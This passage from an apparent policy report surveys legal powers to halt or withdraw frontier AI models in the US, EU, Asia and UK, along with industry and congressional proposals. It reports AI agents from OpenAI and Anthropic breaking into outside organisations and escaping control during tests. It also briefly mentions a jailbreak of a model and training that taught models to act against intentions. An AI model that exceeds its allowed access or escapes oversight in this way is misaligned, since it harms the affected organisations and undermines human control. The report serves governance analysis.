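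The government could reply that it is regulating what a model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not the ideas it expressed. The government could defend a halt based on cyberattack capability in a similar way. That defence would be weaker if the developer could block exploit-writing alone, because withdrawing the whole model also cuts users off from lawful answers about history or medicine. Officials would have almost no defence if they held a model back because of the political views in its output.

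If the release does count as speech, the procedure matters too. The Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a film censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and allow a prompt court decision. The June letter to Anthropic had none of these features. A secret framework with no published route of appeal would have the same problem if officials used it to block releases.

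The objection is probably strongest for open-weight models, because posting files for anyone to read and adapt resembles ordinary publishing more than running a service does. Nobody can undo the release of these models, either. Courts have occasionally allowed the government to block publication. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, because blocking the article no longer kept that information secret. Halting one AI model similarly achieves little once others can do the same things.

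The Fifth Amendment also requires due process, which usually means the government must give a company notice and a chance to respond before depriving it of property. Courts allow exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a dangerous mine immediately, without a hearing first. The owner could get one soon afterwards.

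National security does not remove these rights. In 2014 a federal appeals court considered an order forcing Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farm projects near an American naval site. The judges held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the president decided.

Amodei argued Anthropic's case in three calls before the letter arrived, which may have been enough for an emergency lasting a few days. But he had only verbal evidence to answer, and Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. If the halt had continued for months, Anthropic would have had a good claim to written reasons and any unclassified evidence. The mining law in *Hodel* required officials to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, whereas Lutnick's letter set no deadline for reconsidering the order.

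## What the law allows in the European Union and elsewhere

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law written for AI, the AI Act of 2024, under which a regulator can tell a company to withdraw a model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Claude. National authorities supervise most "high-risk" systems, which use AI for a sensitive purpose such as screening job applicants or controlling a power grid. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls this arrangement hybrid enforcement.

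### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the dangers these duties address, including loss of control, offensive cyber capability, and chemical and biological incidents. Providers must assess and reduce these risks, but don't need permission to release a model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, urged companies in October to publish new models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

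The power to halt a model is in Article 93 of the Act. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with its general duties, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Oddly, the article sets no specific ground for a withdrawal, the strongest measure, although the Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern before it can request a repair on grounds of systemic risk. European courts would still require a withdrawal to be proportionate, so the Commission would probably have to show that a milder measure would not work. The article also sets no time limit and no conditions for the model's return.

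Under Article 101, a provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is much more than the $1 million maximum in California, but 3% of annual turnover is only about eleven days' worth. If a company earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, the maximum fine would equal about 55 days of its EU turnover. A company that expected a withdrawal to last longer than that could profit by refusing, at least until the Commission fined it again. The article mentions periodic penalty payments, which could remove this incentive, but doesn't clearly give the Commission the power to impose them.

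### From a request for information to an order

A withdrawal would normally go through these steps:

1. The Commission asks the company for information under Article 91. It sets the deadline itself and can fine the company for a false or incomplete answer.
2. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, evaluates the model under Article 92. It may do so if the company's answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, and it must first consult a board of member states' representatives.
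3. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.
4. If the danger remains, the Commission requests a restriction, withdrawal or recall.
5. If the company refuses, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, hears its response and can then impose a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

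The Commission added detail in July with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission's evaluators may demand as much access to a model's weights and the computers that host it as the company's own employees have. They may also require the company to switch off logging that would record their tests. This is sensible, because a developer that knew the questions could prepare the model for them.

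The regulation gives a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. This is the only fixed period in the main steps, and it protects the company. The Commission has no deadline for finishing an evaluation or reaching a decision, so the full procedure could easily take longer than the 18 days that the American controls on Fable 5 lasted.

The Commission may also order interim measures before opening proceedings for a fine if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. This power is the closest European equivalent to Lutnick's letter, but the Commission could not use it on the basis of danger alone. It would also need a prima facie finding that the company had broken the Act.

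The legal basis for this route is open to challenge. The Act authorises the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A company could argue that a power to block a model is too important to create in procedural rules, especially since Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures. The regulation also sets no time limit on emergency orders. A company could ask the EU courts to suspend an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

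### The Code of Practice and the company's own judgement

The Act's duties are general, so the Commission lets companies show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Tech Policy Press. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Act still binds companies that did not sign, but they must show compliance another way.

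Signatories to the safety chapter promise to define in advance which systemic risks they consider acceptable. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks stay within those limits, with a margin for error. If the risks are too high, the signatory must take appropriate measures, which can include withholding, restricting or recalling the model. On paper, this commitment goes further than a power over releases because it also covers development and use.

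The obvious criticism is that the company itself chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. One company could treat any model that writes working exploits as unacceptable, while another could rule out only models that can attack well-protected networks, and both would be keeping their promise.

Signatories must send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, which somewhat weakens the criticism. Officials can dispute the reasoning in these documents and use their powers under the Act. But they need enough experts to do so, and Agence Europe reports that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

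### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. An official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on September 9 that the Commission had sent its first requests for information, but did not name the recipients.

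Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had both broken into outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

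On October 9, the European Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. The panel has 60 independent experts, including Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, so people outside the companies and the government have a role in starting an evaluation.

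By early December the Commission was still at the first step. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not publicly sought to make either company withdraw a model.

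Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. The disputed wording, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Most of the agents in OpenAI's test ran on a research model that the company says it never intended to release, so OpenAI has a strong case that they are exempt.

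The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act uses to mean a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The agents' escape is hard to describe as such a trial, even though they reached the real world.

The Commission has better arguments. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched broadly on July 9, two days before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. If that launch included the EU, the exemption for work before release no longer covered the model. The Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may come from their "development", and Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

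Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports both sides. It states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. The safety organisation Apollo Research argues that deploying a model inside the company ends the research phase, so the Act should apply. It concedes that this is uncertain for general-purpose models, because the provision on the Act's scope mentions placing them on the market but not putting them into service.

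European Commission guidance covers internal use in processes that are essential to providing a product or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that maintains the code behind a public chatbot could meet this test. A model that has only attacked practice targets probably would not, unless its escape counts as affecting people's rights. The Commission has asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

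OpenAI could also argue that the Commission can't punish it for what happened in July, because the duties took effect in August 2025 but the Commission's power to fine began only in August 2026, after the attacks. The Commission's case would be safer if it focused on GPT-5.6 Sol and on weaknesses that lasted beyond August 2. Even if the Commission won, ordering a withdrawal would not affect a research model that was never on the European market. A request to reduce the risk would be more useful.

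### National powers over high-risk systems

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, regardless of its capability. The Commission is therefore mainly responsible for a chatbot that can break into networks, while a national authority is responsible for a much weaker program that ranks job applicants.

Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have a button or similar means for a person to stop them, and to stop in a safe state. Perez objects that such provisions seldom specify who may stop the system, when they may do so, or what counts as safe. For example, an AI that controls a chemical plant can't safely stop with the valves open. A stop button also helps only if someone presses it. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him without pressing the marked button beside them, and he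 died ten days later.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the "deployer", the organisation using a system, to act first. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority. A hospital with a faulty triage program, for example, would not have to wait for an official to investigate.

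The authority's procedure, in Article 79, has firmer deadlines than the Commission's. If the authority finds that a system breaks the Act, it tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the other national authorities. They and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the system involves a practice the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If anyone objects, the Commission decides under Article 81.

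Article 82 also lets an authority require a company to remove the danger from a high-risk system that obeys every rule but is still dangerous. The Commission then reviews whether the measure was justified. This is a better model for halting frontier AI than the emergency route for general-purpose models, because safety rules will never cover every danger. Under Article 83, a company that persistently fails to register its system or put the required safety mark on it can lose access to the market, even if the system works perfectly.

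Most of these powers have little to apply to yet. Article 79 has applied since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online guide to the law. But according to the European Commission, the duties on systems used for sensitive purposes start on December 2, 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. The deployer's duty to suspend use starts on the same dates. Until then, national authorities can mostly act only against prohibited practices, such as social scoring, and breaches of the transparency rules.

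### South Korea, Vietnam, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial amount for a large developer. Under an older law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of a central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body. The company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. This ground is clear and doesn't depend on a violation, but it fits a malfunctioning robot better than a model that might help with a cyberattack next month.

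Under Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, the power to stop a system depends on a serious incident. When one occurs, the developer or provider must fix, suspend or withdraw the system, and state agencies can require it to do so if necessary. A law that requires an incident is easier to apply because officials have something to investigate, but it is less useful when tests reveal a danger before anyone has used the model.

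Chinese rules mainly concern the content that services provide to the public. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider that finds unlawful content to stop generating it and correct the model. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the violation is serious, and they can have foreign services blocked. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and a government filing, which gives officials some control before release. The measures exclude companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. As in Europe, the main rules on deployment could therefore fail to cover the most dangerous tests.

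The United Kingdom has no AI statute of this kind. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with developers' cooperation but can't order a company to withdraw one. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to restrict access to an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act, a law written mainly for social media and search. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data. It threatened to do this in 2023 over Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, but took no further action after Snap produced a better risk assessment the next year.

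| Jurisdiction | Who can order a stop | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | The Commission | Withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate"; emergency measures need an apparent violation |
| EU, high-risk systems | National authorities | A violation, or danger despite compliance |
| South Korea | The science minister; heads of central agencies in an emergency | A violation; urgent danger to life or body |
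| Vietnam | State agencies | A serious incident |
| China | Internet and other regulators | Unlawful content or another violation |
| United Kingdom | Courts, at Ofcom's request; the data protection regulator | Violations of online safety or data protection law |

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, covering all of these jurisdictions except possibly Britain, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The count depends on which instruments Perez chose and how he read them, but Article 93 supports his finding about resumption.

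The survey counts only instruments about AI, so it doesn't show that governments are powerless. Regulators outside the United States have also used older or more general laws to halt AI services.

### The Italian orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also said that ChatGPT gave false information about real people. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy.

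On April 11 the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had until the end of the month to explain its data use, give people a way to object to it, and ask users to confirm their age. It had longer to introduce a proper age-verification system. OpenAI made enough changes for ChatGPT to return on April 28. Studies disagree about how much the block reduced Italian programmers' output.

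This halt was better designed than the American one of June 2026. The Garante published its reasons within a day and its conditions within two weeks, and OpenAI could meet those conditions. The Garante objected to ChatGPT's mistakes about people, which no developer could have prevented, but it accepted a way for those people to request correction or deletion.

The Garante's order against DeepSeek was less effective. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected, where it stored the data and how it used the data for training. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the Garante called this answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but the order could not affect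 copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models that people had downloaded.

The Garante opened an investigation but set no end date for the order. South Korea's data protection authority got a clearer result with a milder measure. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in the country on the authority's advice, but existing users could keep using it. Downloads resumed on April 28 after the company revised its privacy policy. DeepSeek's willingness to cooperate probably explains the different results better than the wording of either measure.

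Data protection law lets a regulator act within days by imposing a temporary ban while it investigates, but only over a problem with personal data. A model that can write exploits may comply with every privacy rule. If a regulator used a privacy complaint to stop it, the company could fix the privacy problem and release the model again with the same capability.

### The national blocks on Grok

In January 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within the week. All three governments relied on their existing powers over online services and content. They did not have to predict what the model might do, because the images were already circulating.

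Malaysia had sent the company notices first and found its reply inadequate because the reply relied mainly on users to report abuse. X limited image generation to paying customers on January 9 and announced a few days later that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. The Philippines restored access on January 21 and Malaysia on January 23, after the company gave assurances or added safeguards. Indonesia followed on February 1, on the condition that it could block Grok again if the violations resumed.

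The blocks lasted about one to three weeks. It is hard to tell how much they contributed to the repair, because Britain and the EU were also pressuring X without blocking the service. Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, and the Commission opened one on January 26 under its law on online platforms.

The harm came from Grok's image editing, so X could have switched off that feature and left the rest of the chatbot running. The governments could not restrict the feature themselves, so blocking all of Grok was defensible while X refused to restrict it adequately. They could also check the fix by asking Grok for the forbidden images. Officials will seldom have such a simple test when they halt a model because it might find unknown flaws in software or escape its developer's control.

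## Proposals for a statutory power to block deployment

On June 10, 2026, two days before the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models offline, the company called for a law that would let the government block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that Dario Amodei wanted frontier models to be tested and audited, as cars, aircraft and drugs are. If a model fell short, its release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". OpenAI had published a rival plan eight days earlier, and a bill with an emergency shutdown power followed in July. The proposals differ most on whether officials may act before anyone is hurt and whose evidence they may use.

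### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that meet two conditions. They must develop models that take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt, regardless of what its model could do. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capability may make sense later.

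Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models, and publish a review. To stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and assign those with good ratings at random.

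Anthropic presents the power to block a model as one of several possible approaches. The agency would review the published material and look for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

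Only the fourth depends on the model being dangerous. The first three would let the agency act without anyone having shown that a model is dangerous, which puts the burden of producing sound evidence on the developer.

After a violation, the agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer had corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could seek restrictions on models already in use.

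Anthropic also lists limits on the agency, which legislators could combine as they liked:

- Court enforcement: the agency would have to sue to obtain a remedy. If catastrophe were imminent, it could impose a provisional one, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
- Narrow discretion: the agency could act only on the four violations, never on its own assessment of the risk.
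- Equal treatment: the agency would hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and a developer could challenge a remedy through fast-track court review.

With all of these limits in force, the government could hardly have issued the June order. The NSA's opinion of Fable 5 would have counted as the government's own assessment, so officials would still have needed an evaluator to find a significant risk of catastrophe with the classifiers running, and then a judge to agree.

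That protects well against a hasty order, but it could also delay a necessary one. Evaluators would mainly review six-monthly reports, but someone may find a universal jailbreak three days after a release. Even a provisional order would need one of the four violations. Legislators could close this gap by letting the agency commission an urgent evaluation and act on the result.

The framework is also weaker before a release than Amodei suggests. It requires developers to publish test results when they release a much more capable model, but it doesn't clearly require an outside evaluation beforehand. The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", so an agency might first learn of the danger when the public already had access. However, the six-monthly reports would have to cover any substantially riskier models that the company uses internally, so an evaluator could spot a problem while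 only staff were using the model.

### The AI Kill Switch bill

Representative Ted Lieu introduced his bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. The July 13 draft applies to AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and, with their affiliates, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

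Covered companies would have to be able to cut off a single account, end all users' access, stop the model's computation and shut the system down. They would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The Secretary would consider requiring milder tools, such as the ability to slow a model, disable one capability, or move a customer that depends on the model to an earlier version. These tools would make it easier to halt a model that hospitals or power companies rely on.

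The emergency power works as follows in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives:

1. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, and warns users. Officials then verify that it has complied, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
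4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

A company that disobeys an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would soon ruin it. A company that took in $100 million a day could pay the higher fine and keep four-fifths of its revenue. The Attorney General could also ask a court to force a company to comply.

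This appeal is much better than anything Anthropic had in June, but the first person to review the order would be the official who issued it. The bill sets no deadline for the court, no expiry date for the order, and no conditions for lifting it.

The biggest limitation is that the Secretary can act only after a covered incident has happened, and the definition excludes everything that happens in red-teaming or other structured testing. Suppose OpenAI had decided in August to release Astra immediately, although it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold. The Secretary could not have used the emergency power to stop the release, because no incident on the bill's list had happened and having a dangerous capability does not count as one. The power would not have covered Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 either, because the jailbreak harmed nobody and the model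 did what its user wanted.

The Secretary must consider requiring companies to build graduated controls for use before an incident, when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of one. So a company might have to build these controls, but the government could order their use only after an incident. Congress could fix this by allowing short emergency orders on evidence of a credible and serious risk. That would make the power much broader, and an appeal to the same Secretary would no longer be enough protection.

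### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. CAISI would test each model with its safeguards and recommend changes, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

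In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that a "mandatory" evaluation on these terms is close to advisory. Publicity and the fear of lawsuits may deter a company from ignoring most findings. They are much less useful against a catastrophe, because paying damages afterwards doesn't undo it.

The deadline is another weakness. If CAISI could finish 24 evaluations a year and developers submitted 36, a third of the models could be released unexamined. A government could also weaken oversight just by cutting CAISI's budget. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. This is a sensible compromise, since the developer would still know the longest it might have to wait before release.

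OpenAI proposes one consequence that would cost developers money, which is that federal agencies should not use frontier systems that have skipped a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that failed the evaluation could still sell its system to everyone else.

The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants the federal framework to override state rules on the same risks. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before CAISI had the methods to replace them, because there is no agreed way yet to measure loss of control or AI's contribution to its own development.

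OpenAI's plan still has merit because it would give the public a government assessment of every leading model without giving any official the power to block a model's release. If CAISI's warnings later proved accurate, Congress would have a better basis for making them binding.

### Two bills from before 2026

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from releasing an AI model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The ban also applied to internal use, except for training, evaluation and similar purposes.

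The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an order before any harm occurred. For serious violations, the court could also have imposed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. A first fine on a $100 million training run could not have exceeded $10 million, so the court order would have been the stronger deterrent.

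Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The rapid progress of cheaper models since then partly supports his objection, which applies to every proposal that relies on size or cost. But it is a reason to improve the threshold, since someone also needs the power to stop a small model that is dangerous.

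Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over material such as code and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to cooperate before release, but their systems would not have to do well in the tests. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent framework to Congress.

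The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, came out in the same week as OpenAI's plan. Khan notes that the draft includes incident reporting and implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. A week later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that neither current law nor any proposal in Congress gave the government enough authority to block a dangerous deployment. Pending bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

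| | Anthropic's framework | AI Kill Switch bill | OpenAI's blueprint | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An agency, or a court at its request | Secretary of Homeland Security | The developer | A court, at the attorney general's request | Energy Department runs the tests |
| Ground for blocking | Four listed violations | A covered incident that has happened | None | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Refusal to take part in testing |
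| Whose evidence | The developer and an independent evaluator | The Secretary | CAISI, which can only advise | The developer, outside auditors and the state | The department and the developer |
| Speed | Months, or a provisional order in an emergency | Immediate | Developer may release once the deadline passes | As fast as a court acts | Before deployment |
| Review | Fast-track court review | The Secretary, then an appeals court | No order to review | Court decides first | Ordinary courts |
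| Penalty | Fines tied to global revenue | Up to $20 million a day | Not specified | Up to 10% of training compute cost, 30% for a repeat | At least $1 million a day |

### Limits by agreement among developers

In November, OpenAI proposed limits that would apply earlier, during training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made this a general principle on November 30. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

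Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one word fragment at a time and gives a probability to each possible next fragment. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then over N fragments:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

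Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises these drawbacks.

Loss does not reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

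Developers could also worsen a model's perplexity on purpose while barely reducing its usefulness. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. If one fragment of text in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of e^−100, its average loss rises by about 0.1 and its perplexity by about 11%.

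Finally, Kaplan objects that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. Flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that capability rose about half as fast among open-weight models with the same perplexity as among the leading open-weight models overall. If this held for closed models, a perfect limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. The effect could be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else.

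Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers that might justify a halt, but evaluators would find them harder to measure.

Perplexity would be more useful for deciding which models to examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment attributed to someone at METR that perplexity is a better measure than raw computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. A statute could require an evaluation when a model passed a threshold for either computing power or perplexity. A developer that gamed one threshold might still trigger the other, and the worst result of a misleading figure would be an unnecessary test.

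### Punishing critics

Any official who can halt a model because it is dangerous can also use that power against a company for other reasons. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of reason is behind a decision. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

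Courts have split over these designations. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

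The two decisions don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different laws, but one found illegal punishment and the other found legitimate caution in the same dispute. A judge reviewing a halt could face the same problem, since a real danger and a wish to punish can both be present. A company's ideology has no bearing on whether its model can break into a bank, yet Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* repeats a complaint from a source familiar with the administration's thinking that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" between them.

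Court approval would help, because officials would have to present their evidence to someone who does not work for them. However, judges often defer to the government on national security, and in an emergency their approval would come after the halt had begun. That can be too late for the company. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball's argument that developers make their money in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts three months, an 18-day halt uses up a fifth of it. The company would not get that time back if a court lifted the order, and neither Anthropic's framework nor the Kill Switch bill would compensate it.

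Narrow grounds for blocking deployment would probably do more to limit officials' discretion. Any developer that can update or shut off its model has some influence over it, so the argument that succeeded in the appeals court could apply to almost any supplier of hosted AI. Officials could then choose which company to act against. The Kill Switch bill has the same problem because its definition of loss of control covers any unintended goal. The four violations in Anthropic's proposal leave officials less discretion, although "significant risk" would still need a definition that evaluators could apply consistently.

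A duty of equal treatment would let a company ask why a rival with the same test results remained on the market. It would do little for the first developer to reach a new level, which has no rival to compare itself with. It would therefore have been little help to Anthropic on June 12, when an administration official maintained that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level. The duty would matter more a few weeks later, when the government would have to treat the next company the same way or explain the difference.

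Requiring officials to publish their reasons would make the other protections work better. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so Anthropic could not show that his reasons were false or applied equally to others. Officials can still invent a respectable reason, but they then have to defend it, and it limits what they can demand before lifting the order. They could keep details of an exploit secret and still publish the type of danger, the evidence they relied on and the condition for lifting the order.

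These four safeguards would make it hard to use a long formal halt to punish a company. They would do less to prevent short halts or threats that never become orders. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June because officials asked it to, and no court can review a request. A statute could require officials to publish, within a few days, every request to delay a release, so that Congress and competitors could at least see who was receiving special treatment.

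### Favouring incumbents

Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds partly address this criticism by exempting start-ups. Khan replies that evaluations and audits would still act as a "tollbooth" when a smaller company tries to reach the frontier. A compliance cost of $25 million a year would be 5% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.1% for one earning $25 billion.

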